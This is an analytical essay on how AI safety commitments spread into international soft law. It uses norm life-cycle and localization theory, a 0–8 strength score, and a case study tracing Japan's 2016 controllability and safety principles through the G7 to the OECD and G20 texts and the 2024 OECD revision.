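# How AI safety norms spread from single governments into international soft law

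## Soft law on AI: who makes it and how its strength is measured

International soft law on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of written commitments that states or companies accept without making them legally binding, such as principles, recommendations, codes of conduct, summit declarations and United Nations resolutions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a count of more than 600 soft-law programmes on AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) used an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, to count 166 initiatives by international organisations and 154 by national authorities between 2015 and 2021. Treaties are much rarer. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it was still not binding in March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success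 Look Like?* (2026).

Some of these texts start with a single government, which drafts principles for safe AI and takes them to an international body. Parts of the draft then reappear in a document that dozens of states endorse. Two theories from international relations, the norm life cycle and norm localization, describe how a norm (a shared standard of proper behaviour) spreads in this way.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether soft law is law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, quote the jurist Prosper Weil, who considered such commitments "simply not law at all". Their own definition includes nonbinding promises that create expectations about future conduct. They give as a borderline case the SALT II arms treaty, which the United States signed with the Soviet Union in 1979 but never ratified. The Reagan administration later announced that it would respect the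 treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides kept to them for several years.

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that whether people see legal hardness as binary or as a matter of degree depends largely on their role. A judge has to decide whether a text is binding, while a negotiator who is still drafting can make a commitment firmer or looser in several ways. Both views are useful for AI, because the binary test determines which texts count as soft law and the scale makes it possible to compare them.

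### Why states prefer it to treaties

Shaffer and Pollack report from the literature that soft law is easier to negotiate than binding law, intrudes less on sovereignty, and leaves states room to learn and revise. States can also adopt it without domestic approval, which in the United States can mean a Senate vote. Companies can use soft law directly, which matters a good deal for AI because they build most of the systems, while normally only states and international organisations conclude treaties.

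States often negotiate important agreements and then make them non-binding, which large firms would rarely do after spending months on a major contract. Guzman and Meyer explain this partly by the losses that follow a broken promise. A state that breaks a treaty damages its reputation and may face retaliation, but its partners do not gain what it loses. If some breaches are likely whatever form the agreement takes, a weaker promise can therefore leave everyone better off. They also give a reason that fits AI closely. When nobody knows whether a rule will suit future conditions, soft law lets a state depart from it and lead others to do the same without a formal renegotiation.

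Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, applied these trade-offs to AI. They found that uncertainty about the technology, disagreement among powerful states and the need to act quickly all favour soft law. But violations would be hard to detect and the temptation to cheat would be high, which favours binding rules with strong oversight. They advised starting with recommendations and standards, as states have done, and hardening them later.

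### What it can do without a court

Legislators sometimes reuse the wording of soft law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, takes its definition of an AI system from a nonbinding OECD text (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). Soft law also sets expectations that can become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and states later turned much of it into a binding covenant.

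Soft law's third function is reporting. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish accounts of how they follow the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. They are expected to take part, but no law requires it. A court could later treat a company's report as evidence of due care. Darapaneni and colleagues write that soft law otherwise creates no enforceable duty, and that it offers a place where "a state that will not legislate can appear to govern".

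### The bodies that write it

The members of the Group of Seven (G7) are the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada, and the European Union also takes part. The chair rotates every year, and the government that holds it shapes the agenda. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) follows the G7's early work on AI through the presidencies of Japan in 2016, Italy in 2017 and Canada in 2018.

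The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member states, most of them rich, and a permanent staff. It adopts Recommendations, which are not binding but which members are expected to follow. Non-member states can also adhere to them. Its Recommendation on AI had 47 adherents in 2024. The G20, which includes the G7 countries and large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, based its own AI principles on the OECD's.

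The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a regional bloc that works by consensus, and its guidance on AI leaves each member's laws in place. Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions on AI but has no formal power to legislate. The AI summits are the newest venue and have no organisation behind them. A host government invites other governments, companies and researchers, and drafts a declaration that states may sign or refuse. The series has run from Bletchley Park in 2023 through Seoul and Paris to New Delhi in 2026.

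Nearly all these processes have a "multi-stakeholder" stage, in which companies, academics and campaign groups comment on ideas or early drafts. Natorski argues that governments still have the decisive say in setting the agenda, negotiating the text and carrying it out. When states negotiated the Council of Europe's convention, for instance, they excluded observers from the most sensitive stage because the United States asked them to.

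A body's membership affects how far its texts can spread. Non-members can choose to join an OECD Recommendation, while an ASEAN guide addresses ASEAN's own members. Shaffer and Pollack show that states unhappy with an existing rule often promote a competing text in a body more favourable to them, so a new declaration on a subject may be an attempt to weaken an older one.

### Which promises concern safety

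Much of the language in these documents has little to do with preventing disasters. Tallberg and colleagues list the values that recur in discussions of AI governance: transparency, inclusion, accountability, participation, deliberation, fairness and beneficence. The list does not include safety. International texts that mention danger tend to pair it with opportunity, placing a warning about misuse after a passage on economic growth or development.

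A safety-relevant commitment is a promise meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The main examples are testing before release, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting and limits on acceptable risk. These overlap with the four areas of national rules that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents.

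Some terms cover both safety and other concerns. "Transparency" may mean telling customers that they are talking to a machine or publishing the results of tests for help with biological weapons, and only the latter is safety-relevant in this sense. "Security" may likewise mean protecting customers' personal data or preventing the theft of a powerful model. A promise to check a hiring tool for racial bias may matter more to most people than any of this, but it addresses a different problem and should be counted separately.

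### A score from 0 to 8

Checking whether a commitment weakens from one text to the next requires a way to compare wordings. The usual starting point is *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which breaks the "hardness" of a rule into three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule is legally binding. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. The three can vary independently. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to any outside body.

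Abbott and colleagues deliberately left a rule's content out of these dimensions, since a nonbinding declaration and a treaty can say exactly the same thing. For AI safety, leaving it out would hide too much, because a firm, exact promise to label AI-generated pictures would outrank a looser one about biological weapons. The strength score therefore adds a fourth part, coverage of serious risks. A clause gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the four parts.

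| Part | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Advice or encouragement ("should") | A promise without legal force ("will", "commit to") | A legal duty |
| Precision | No way to tell whether anyone complies | A recognisable kind of action, with wide discretion | Clear who must do what, and when |
| Delegation | Those who make the promise judge themselves | An outside body tests, monitors or receives reports | An outside body can make binding decisions |
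| Coverage | No serious harm in view | Safety in general, or one named serious risk | Two or more named serious risks |

Soft law cannot earn the second point for obligation, so it can score at most 7. The scale has an eighth point because some promises later enter national statutes. Abbott and colleagues treat escape clauses such as "where appropriate" as a loss of obligation. Here they lower only the precision score, because they let the developer decide when the promise applies and because the same phrase should not lower a clause's score twice.

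To see how the scoring works, suppose a voluntary code says "developers should pay attention to safety". "Should" is only advice, nobody could prove that a developer had failed to pay attention, and the clause gives outsiders no role. It scores 1 because its only point is for mentioning safety.

Suppose the code contains this sentence instead: "developers will have each model tested by an outside evaluator before release and publish the result". "Will" makes a promise without legal force, which scores 1. The actor, the act and the deadline are all clear, so precision gets 2, although the wording leaves open how thorough the test must be. The evaluator can examine the model but cannot stop its release, so delegation gets 1. The coverage score is doubtful because the sentence names no risk, and a developer could satisfy it with a bias audit. If the sentence is read generously, as a clause about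 safety testing in general, coverage gets 1 and the total is 5.

Three changes would add the missing three points. The sentence would score 6 if a parliament wrote it into law, 7 if a regulator could also block release, and 8 if it also required testing whether a model can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Adding the parts with equal weight is convenient but can distort the ranking. Abbott and colleagues warn that none of their dimensions can be fully measured. Their own ranking weights obligation most heavily, then delegation, then precision. A hypothetical statute that merely orders developers to "promote safe AI", with no regulator to enforce it, scores 3, less than the voluntary testing clause, though many lawyers would call it harder law. Vague wording also matters less when a strong court or agency can define it, as European judges did with the Common Market's early competition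 rules. AI soft law seldom has such a body, and in practice states and companies interpret their own promises. So when two texts have similar totals, the four separate scores matter more than the total.

All of these scores rate wording, not conduct, and a higher score need not mean a larger effect. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a precise limit of 55. Companies that accept the same wording can also behave very differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about keeping their promises to the American government. The average score was 53 percent and the highest was 83 percent.

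### Signing, copying and changing conduct

"Uptake" is similarly hard to define, because governments can adopt a text in ways that require very different amounts of effort. Signing requires the least effort and is public and easy to count, but it may change nothing at home.

Copying a commitment into national rules takes more work, but not all such rules are binding. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas surveyed, though only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. None outside the European Union legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. The survey records which provisions exist, but showing that one came from an international text requires separate evidence, such as shared wording or an explicit reference.

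A change in conduct is the level that matters most for safety and the hardest to establish. Enacting an imported rule does not guarantee such a change, because, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith note, the rule's effect on practice depends on whether the people concerned regard it as legitimate. Compliance does not prove a change either. Shaffer and Pollack adopt a distinction between compliance, where behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule caused the behaviour. A company that already tested its models before signing a pledge to test them complies from the first day, even though the pledge has not changed its behaviour. Showing an effect requires evidence of what the company did before it signed, and some reason to think it would have continued doing the same without the pledge.

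## Two theories of how norms spread: the life cycle and localization

Two theories dominate the study of why some states adopt a norm and others do not. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, followed norms across the whole system of states and looked for the point at which most governments start to adopt them. Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, studied the receiving states, where local officials and scholars rework a foreign norm before their governments accept it. The evidence for both theories comes from women's suffrage, the laws of war and Asian security, so it is unclear how well either fits AI.

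Finnemore and Sikkink also explain how a researcher can detect a norm without assuming that anyone obeys it. A norm carries a sense of what actors ought to do, so those who break it usually feel they must explain themselves. For example, American officials gave reasons why they still needed land mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary without an emerging norm against such mines.

### The three stages of the life cycle

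The life cycle begins with norm entrepreneurs, the people or organisations who want others to adopt a new norm. The battle of Solferino in 1859 led Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, to campaign for the protection of wounded soldiers and those who treat them. He helped found what became the Red Cross, and he and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people's motives without empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. Entrepreneurs persuade largely by finding the right words. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress until they began to call the practice mutilation and to present it as violence against women.

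Entrepreneurs also need an organisation from which to promote their norms, and its staff can change those norms. World Bank economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. An AI norm that passes through the OECD, also an economic body, could change in a similar way. Most norms also have to enter international rules before they spread widely, because written rules define what counts as a violation. Women's suffrage spread through much of the world without this step.

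Once enough states have accepted a norm, the cascade begins. Governments adopt the norm faster, even where no domestic movement demands it. States that already follow it, together with international organisations and campaign networks, press the rest with praise, criticism and sometimes material rewards or sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialization. It works because governments want to belong, leaders want to be well regarded, and citizens judge a government partly by its standing abroad.

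In the last stage, internalization, the norm becomes routine and people stop arguing about it. Hardly anyone still debates whether women should vote, for example. It took from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930 for twenty countries to grant women's suffrage, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Professional training helps norms become routine, because lawyers, doctors and soldiers learn the values of their profession along with its techniques and bring those values with them when they join government agencies.

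In the life cycle account, the number of adopters changes while the norm stays much the same. Krook and True (2012), in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*, object that norms keep changing after they emerge. They compared two norms of equality between the sexes: balanced numbers of women and men in decision-making, and "gender mainstreaming", which asks officials to consider how every policy affects each sex. The norms came from separate policy fields and converged briefly in the mid-1990s. After that, they found, the norms developed largely separately and were often in tension. Counting the states in favour of "gender equality" would not have revealed this, and the phrase "AI safety" is at least as open to different meanings.

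*Agency of the governed* (Wiener 2017) goes further and rejects top-down accounts of diffusion, because people who live under a norm are entitled to question it. On this view, contestation continues after a government signs.

Finnemore and Sikkink anticipated part of the criticism, writing that new norms emerge in "a highly contested normative space" and that many never spread widely. But they place most of the conflict at the beginning and say little about how a norm's content changes during a cascade. According to *From norm contestation to norm implementation*, theories of contestation do not identify well who takes part in disputes or how those disputes lead to change. The life cycle theory, by contrast, specifies its actors and includes claims that researchers can check by counting.

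According to *Drilling down in norm diffusion*, a paper on global health, few scholars of international relations have followed a norm inside a country after its government adopted it. A government that joined for its reputation may sign and do nothing more, which scholars call ceremonial adoption. Finnemore and Sikkink answer that campaigners can publicise the gap between a government's words and its conduct, and they cite research in which leaders changed human-rights policies to repair their image. This works only if someone can see the gap, which for AI models usually requires outside testing or honest reports from the developer. These are among the things a safety norm is supposed to bring about.

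### The one-third threshold and critical states

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it. In 1930, twenty states had women's suffrage, roughly a third of the states at the time. By May 1997, some 60 states, again about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by the end of that year 124 had accepted the Ottawa treaty against them. Finnemore and Sikkink call the hypothesis tentative and concede that nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict it.

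Both campaigns succeeded, so they cannot show whether other norms won over a third of states and then stalled. This leaves the figure open to an objection from Bloomfield (2015). *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* argues that scholars have biased their choice of cases by giving norm entrepreneurs a special status. It proposes also studying "norm antipreneurs", actors who defend the existing rules and have the easier task where those rules are firmly established.

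*Rising powers and norm contestation* describes a less open kind of resistance by "norm begrudgers", rising powers that dislike an emerging norm but support it in public because outside support for it is strong. Begrudgers increase the number of adopters but bring little commitment to the norm.

Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. South Africa under Nelson Mandela mattered for its moral stature. Not every critical state has to adopt the norm, since the land mine norm cascaded even though the United States refused to join the Ottawa treaty.

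By this criterion, the United States and China are critical to any norm about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) because they host most of the developers. The developers themselves may also be critical. Finnemore and Sikkink focus on states, but they note that environmental campaigners have sometimes lobbied polluting companies directly, as they did with McDonald's over its packaging.

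### Which norms succeed

Finnemore and Sikkink collected existing hypotheses about what helps a norm spread. One is that clear and specific norms should do better than ambiguous and complex ones. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink had also argued that norms spread well if they promise legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially where the chain from cause to effect is short. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which had many of the same organisers, did not.

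Norms are also more likely to be copied when they come from states that others regard as successful, and governments unsure of their own standing should be the most eager adopters. Amy Gurowitz, whom Finnemore and Sikkink cite, found that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because Japan was insecure about its role as a political leader. Finally, wars and economic depressions discredit old ideas and lead governments to look for new ones.

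Richard Price, for one, did not accept that a norm's subject decides whether it succeeds. He argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, although only they had come under such a prohibition. He thought it helped that campaigners could link them to poison, which states had already banned.

AI safety norms fit these hypotheses unevenly. A promise to test models for help with biological weapons concerns bodily harm, but the causal chain from a careless release to an attack is long and depends on other people's decisions. Harm to one identifiable user is easier to campaign against. If Keck and Sikkink are right, norms against the largest risks may spread more slowly than norms against smaller, more visible ones.

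### Localization: grafting and pruning

Acharya complains that the older literature treats global norms as good, local beliefs as obstacles and local people as pupils. His alternative draws on historians of Southeast Asia, who argued that the region's rulers sought out Indian ideas for their own purposes. A king could strengthen his authority with the Hindu notion of a universal sovereign while his subjects still believed in his innate spiritual energy. Thais placed Buddhist deities beside local spirits in their shrines.

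In localization, local actors rebuild a foreign idea to fit their own beliefs and practices. They do this by grafting, which attaches the new norm to an existing one that has similar requirements, and by pruning, which removes the elements that do not fit. Localization differs from both rejection and displacement, in which the foreign norm replaces the local one, though Acharya acknowledges that localization may lead to displacement in the long run.

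He gives four conditions for it:

- Some of the existing local norms are still strong, while others look discredited or inadequate.
- Credible local people promote the idea, and their peers do not regard them as agents of outsiders.
- The foreign norm resembles a local one closely enough for grafting.
- Borrowing it promises wider recognition for local institutions.

Acharya tested the argument on two proposals that reached ASEAN in the 1990s. One grew out of "common security", the Cold War European idea that adversaries should seek security together through inclusive institutions and mutual reassurance. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed an Asian body modelled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. Members of that conference had accepted intrusive verification of their military activities and had tied regional security to human rights.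 ASEAN's leaders feared that such a body would threaten ASEAN's informal way of working, and they disliked outsiders telling them what to do.

A network of Southeast Asian think tanks then took up the idea, and in discussions with Western scholars it became "cooperative security". The think tanks kept the inclusive membership and the rejection of deterrence, and dropped the legalistic measures and the link to domestic politics. The remaining ideas could be grafted onto ASEAN's refusal to become a military bloc. The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994, with the United States, China and Russia among its members. It had no secretariat, and compliance with its measures was voluntary. The term "conflict resolution" became "elaboration of approaches to conflicts" because it sounded too Western.

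The other proposal drew on humanitarian intervention, the idea that outsiders may step in when a government abuses its people. After the 1997 financial crisis, the Thai foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, asked ASEAN to relax its rule against interference in members' internal affairs. His proposal, "flexible engagement", was a pruned version of humanitarian intervention. It left out sanctions and coercion and only allowed members to comment openly on domestic problems that affected their neighbours. It still failed, and Pitsuwan dropped the term in July 1998. ASEAN created only an informal economic peer review and a crisis group that was told to stay out of internal affairs.

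Acharya uses his four conditions to explain why ASEAN accepted cooperative security but not flexible engagement. Members already doubted their old policy of keeping outside powers out of the region, which cooperative security replaced. But they credited non-interference, which flexible engagement challenged, with having kept the peace among them. Flexible engagement also had no local norm to attach to, and its main advocates were two politicians whom their peers saw as promoting a Western agenda. It threatened ASEAN's prestige, which the security forum had raised. Power explains the outcome less well, because the United States at first opposed the forum, while flexible engagement was closer to American and European preferences.

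The comparison is persuasive against that rival, but all four conditions favoured the forum and worked against flexible engagement, so the two cases cannot show which condition mattered most. The reasoning could also become circular, since it is tempting to call a local norm strong because it survived.

### Norms that travel outward

In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011), Acharya defines norm subsidiarity as the process in which local actors create rules to protect their autonomy from neglect, abuse or domination by more powerful actors. His case study is of Third World countries that acted against Cold War alliances, especially the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. States localize a norm for use at home, but they also direct subsidiary norms at the outside world. *Alternate Norms* extends the idea to regional and global powers that use regional organisations to build norms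 parallel to liberal ones. Weak and strong states can therefore produce rival texts for different reasons.

Localized norms can also influence the international text they came from. *Circular Dynamics of International Norms and Institutions* (2025) describes how localized norms spread to other local settings and to international ones. Prantl and Nakano's *Global Norm Diffusion in East Asia* describes a feedback loop in how China and Japan received the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Acharya himself moved towards this view in *The R2P and norm diffusion* (2013), which noted that the dispute over intervention in Libya led to calls for stricter use of the principle's conditions, such as force only as a last resort. A study of AI norms should therefore look for influence both from international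 norms to local ones and from local norms to international ones.

### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Researchers who study how public policies spread usually distinguish four mechanisms, which can operate under either theory. In coercion, a powerful state or lender makes a policy the condition for something a weaker government needs. In competition, governments adopt a policy because they might otherwise lose investment or market access to rivals. In learning, officials study what a policy achieved elsewhere and change their minds about it. In emulation, governments copy respected peers whether or not the policy has worked for those peers.

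The life cycle's cascade consists mostly of emulation, with some coercion where material sanctions back up criticism. Acharya treats localization as voluntary, which excludes coercion, but localization can still be shallow. In *Constructing Regionalism Domestically*, Rüland found that Indonesian foreign-policy circles increasingly championed European ideas of integration after the financial crisis, but blended them with an older ambition to lead the region. He concludes that regional organisations may come to resemble one another in rhetoric and structure and still differ in their norms.

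Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes many channels through which officials exchange ideas about AI, from informal video calls to standards bodies. Members of the American Congress, for instance, have talked with one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. Such contacts show that learning or emulation was possible, but not which occurred. If a government learned from another, there should be references to results abroad and changes to the borrowed rule. Copied wording in a country without the staff to apply the rule looks more like emulation. The earliest adopters of AI safety rules can hardly have learned from results, because there were none yet. Governments may also write similar rules independently because the same products have reached them all.

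### What the theories predict for AI

*The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Pakpahan and Ermansyah, 2025) applies the life cycle to the Rome Call, six ethical principles that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life issued in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. It treats the academy as a norm entrepreneur, the UN and the OECD as channels of the cascade, and Italian policy and the EU's AI Act as signs of internalization. The study shows how easily one can fit the three stages to almost any text. It credits the Rome Call with influencing an OECD document published in 2019, a year before the Call. Principles such as transparency and accountability were already widely accepted by then, so finding them in a later law does not show where its drafters got them.

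Gasser offers some support for localization. He argues that local values and existing laws limit how well governments can transplant AI norms, and gives the example of the Nordic countries, which build their AI policies around core cultural values. His argument is only a general expectation. The table restates both theories, and subsidiarity, as claims about safety-relevant commitments that evidence could contradict.

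| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Life cycle: threshold | Adoption speeds up after about a third of states, or 65 of the UN's 193 members, accept a commitment | Adoption passes a third without speeding up, or takes off much earlier |
| Life cycle: critical states | A commitment can cascade without the United States or China, but not without both | It cascades while both stay out, or both join and few others follow |
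| Life cycle: content | Clear, specific clauses against physical harm spread furthest | Vague clauses spread while specific ones disappear |
| Life cycle: shocks | Adoption bunches after a crisis that discredits existing policy | Adoption keeps the same pace before and after |
| Localization: fit | Each region keeps what suits its existing norms and prunes what conflicts with them | Regions copy the text whole, or all cut the same clauses |
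| Localization: sponsors | Texts with credible local advocates do better than similar texts from outsiders | Governments adopt outsiders' texts unchanged and without local advocates |
| Subsidiarity | States with little say in a powerful group's text write their own to protect their autonomy | They join that text and propose nothing of their own |

"Adoption" in the table has to refer to one level of uptake at a time. A rush of signatures would support the idea of a cascade, but unchanged national rules and company conduct would count against internalization. Whether developers justify breaking a norm is also useful evidence. If a developer releases a model without a promised test and feels no need to explain why, the norm is weak however many governments have endorsed it.

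The theories differ most clearly over what happens to a norm's wording as it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink expect clarity to help a norm spread and written rules to make it clearer still, so a successful commitment should keep its precision. Acharya's cases suggest that governments that prize non-interference remove the intrusive parts first. If so, an ASEAN text should lose points on the strength score for delegation, which measures outside checking, but a G7 text need not. If delegation scores fall by the same amount in every forum, pressure from companies or ordinary bargaining between states would explain the drop better than local beliefs.

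## Japan's 2016 principles and their route to the OECD and the G20

The G7 began to discuss AI in April 2016, when Japan held the presidency and hosted the group's information and communication technology ministers in Takamatsu. At the meeting, Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, presented eight draft principles for AI developers. Three years later the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard in the field. Within three weeks the G20 had its own version, which China and Russia also accepted.

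The wording on human control and safety changed considerably between Japan's 2016 principles and the OECD and G20 texts, though Japanese officials describe the work as one continuous effort. The first weakening happened in Japan.

### Eight principles at Takamatsu

*Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, a one-page handout from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, listed principles of transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The controllability principle reads "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans", where a network system means AI connected to other systems. Under the safety principle, developers would consider how to avoid danger to the lives and bodies of users and third parties. The ministry wanted the principles to grow into an international guideline and cited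 the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as a reference.

Two weeks earlier, The Nation Thailand's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) had made the plan sound tougher. It reported that Japan wanted international rules with which developers "will have to comply". The article said the rules would probably require a way to make an emergency stop and "correct wrong trains of thought" when a program got out of control. The ministry may never have settled on these requirements, but they show that fear of runaway AI was part of the proposal's background, about a month after a program had beaten one of the world's best Go players.

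The other ministers were polite but noncommittal. Takaichi said they generally supported her call for further discussion, The Japan Times reported. In their joint declaration, the G7 (2016) ministers mentioned AI in one paragraph, alongside robotics and 5G, and promised to consider the wider effects of such technologies while remaining "technology neutral". Only an annex refers to "possible principles", on which Japan, Germany and Italy offered to share information. The ministry's summary, *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), uses "we agreed" for cooperation on connected devices but "Japan proposed" for the study of AI.

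At the closing press conference, Takaichi called on the G7 to develop AI principles with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency (ministry transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*, 2016). The British, EU, Italian, American and German representatives spoke after her, and none mentioned AI. Yet in *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), the ministry official Yukiko Tsuchiya wrote that the participating countries "agreed to her proposal", which Tsuchiya by then described as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". The 2016 documents support the more modest reading that the other governments agreed to keep talking.

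### The 2017 draft guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2017) then had an advisory group of experts expand the handout, and released the result in July 2017 as draft guidelines "for International Discussions". The experts had added a principle on collaboration, bringing the total to nine. Under it, developers should consider whether AI systems can connect and work with one another.

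In Tsuchiya's summary, the principle of controllability now said that developers should "Pay attention to the controllability of AI systems", whereas the aim in 2016 had been to ensure human control. The principle of safety now also covered property, but it referred to harm "through actuators or other devices". That wording suggests robots and vehicles, and probably would not cover a chatbot that gives someone dangerous instructions. The principles themselves called for little more than attention, though the experts' comments on each one gave developers further guidance.

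No foreign government had forced this change. Two of the draft's five "basic philosophies" were to avoid an excessive burden on developers and to share the guidelines as non-binding soft law. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, gives a cultural and a practical explanation for Japan's general preference for soft law. The cultural explanation is that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in all areas, partly because Japan's religious traditions and popular culture treat machines as companions. The practical explanation is that strict rules made in advance are difficult to enact in Japan's legal system, while most Japanese businesses follow government guidance anyway.

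The cultural explanation is hard to reconcile with how the principles began. Takaichi told the press in Takamatsu that AI would someday match human intelligence, and the newspaper report shows that officials were thinking about loss of control. Ichikawa's account of Japan's foreign policy may explain more. Japan cannot set standards through market power as the United States can, or steer global standardization as the EU does. It therefore tries to get countries to agree on core principles, which gives it good reason to choose wording that none of them will refuse.

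### Through Turin to the OECD

The G7's ICT and industry ministers met in Turin in September 2017. They shared a vision of "human-centric" AI that drives innovation and growth, and in an annex they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate. They did not adopt the nine principles, but in the passage that Tsuchiya quotes, they cited the Japanese guidelines as an example of the ongoing exchange of views and recognised a need for more discussion.

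The work then moved to the OECD, whose director for science, technology and innovation had attended the Takamatsu meeting as an observer. In October 2017 the OECD and the Japanese ministry held a two-day conference on AI in Paris. The ministry also supplied staff. In *Greetings from Hosting Government*, Nishigata describes working at the OECD as an economist and policy analyst from 2017 to 2021, between posts at the ministry, and helping to scope and develop the AI principles.

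In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to set up a group of experts. The OECD lists 55 people in the group, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired it. Japan's two members were the professors Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano. The OECD also thanks Kentaro Kotsuki, an official of the Japanese ministry, for contributing. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first adherents as the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

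The Recommendation has five principles for "AI actors" (the organisations and people who build or run AI systems) and five recommendations for governments. None of the principles is about controllability. The nearest equivalent is in the principle on human-centred values, under which AI actors should put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". These safeguards serve the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, so human control had become a way to protect people's rights and was no longer linked to dangerous machines.

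The OECD text is stronger on safety than Japan's draft, which had only asked developers to take safety into consideration. It requires systems to be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle", in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and to pose no "unreasonable safety risk". AI actors should also manage risks systematically at each phase of a system's life.

### What the G20 supported and what it only noted

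Japan hosted the G20 in 2019. The group's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June and annexed a set of AI principles to their statement, which the leaders welcomed in Osaka later that month. The G20 (2019) text repeats the OECD's five principles word for word, apart from spelling, and also prints the five recommendations to governments. The G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations.

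The G20 governments endorsed the principles, which are mostly duties for companies and other AI actors. They only acknowledged the recommendations, under which governments should invest in research, review their regulations, prepare workers for change and cooperate "in the OECD and other global and regional fora". They also left out the OECD's definitions and its instruction to a committee to monitor how governments carry out the Recommendation.

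Two Russians, one of them from the economics ministry, sat in the OECD's expert group. The group's list of members and contributors includes no one representing China, which therefore received a finished text from an organization it did not belong to. Acharya's theory of localization predicts that governments prune foreign norms that conflict with their own. By that theory, China should have objected to "democratic values" and "internationally recognized labor rights", but both phrases are in the G20 text.

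China and Russia appear to have accepted the wording because it committed them to so little. The G20 ministers described the principles as "non-binding" in their statement. The text carried the G20's name, so neither country had to join an OECD instrument or let an OECD committee follow its progress. These terms would suit "begrudgers", governments that support a norm in public without much commitment to it, but they are not enough to establish what Chinese and Russian negotiators actually wanted.

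At the next G20, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, digital ministers dropped the distinction between supporting and noting and declared their support for both halves. Their statement appears in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. Each government committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities". That is a stronger promise than the "supports" of 2019, but each government could decide what it had committed to.

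### The 2024 revision

The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and several later laws use it. In May 2024 ministers revised the principles in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adding a clause under robustness, security and safety. It says mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". In the principle on human rights and democratic values, ministers changed "capacity for human determination" to "capacity for human agency and oversight" and added a reference to deliberate and accidental misuse.

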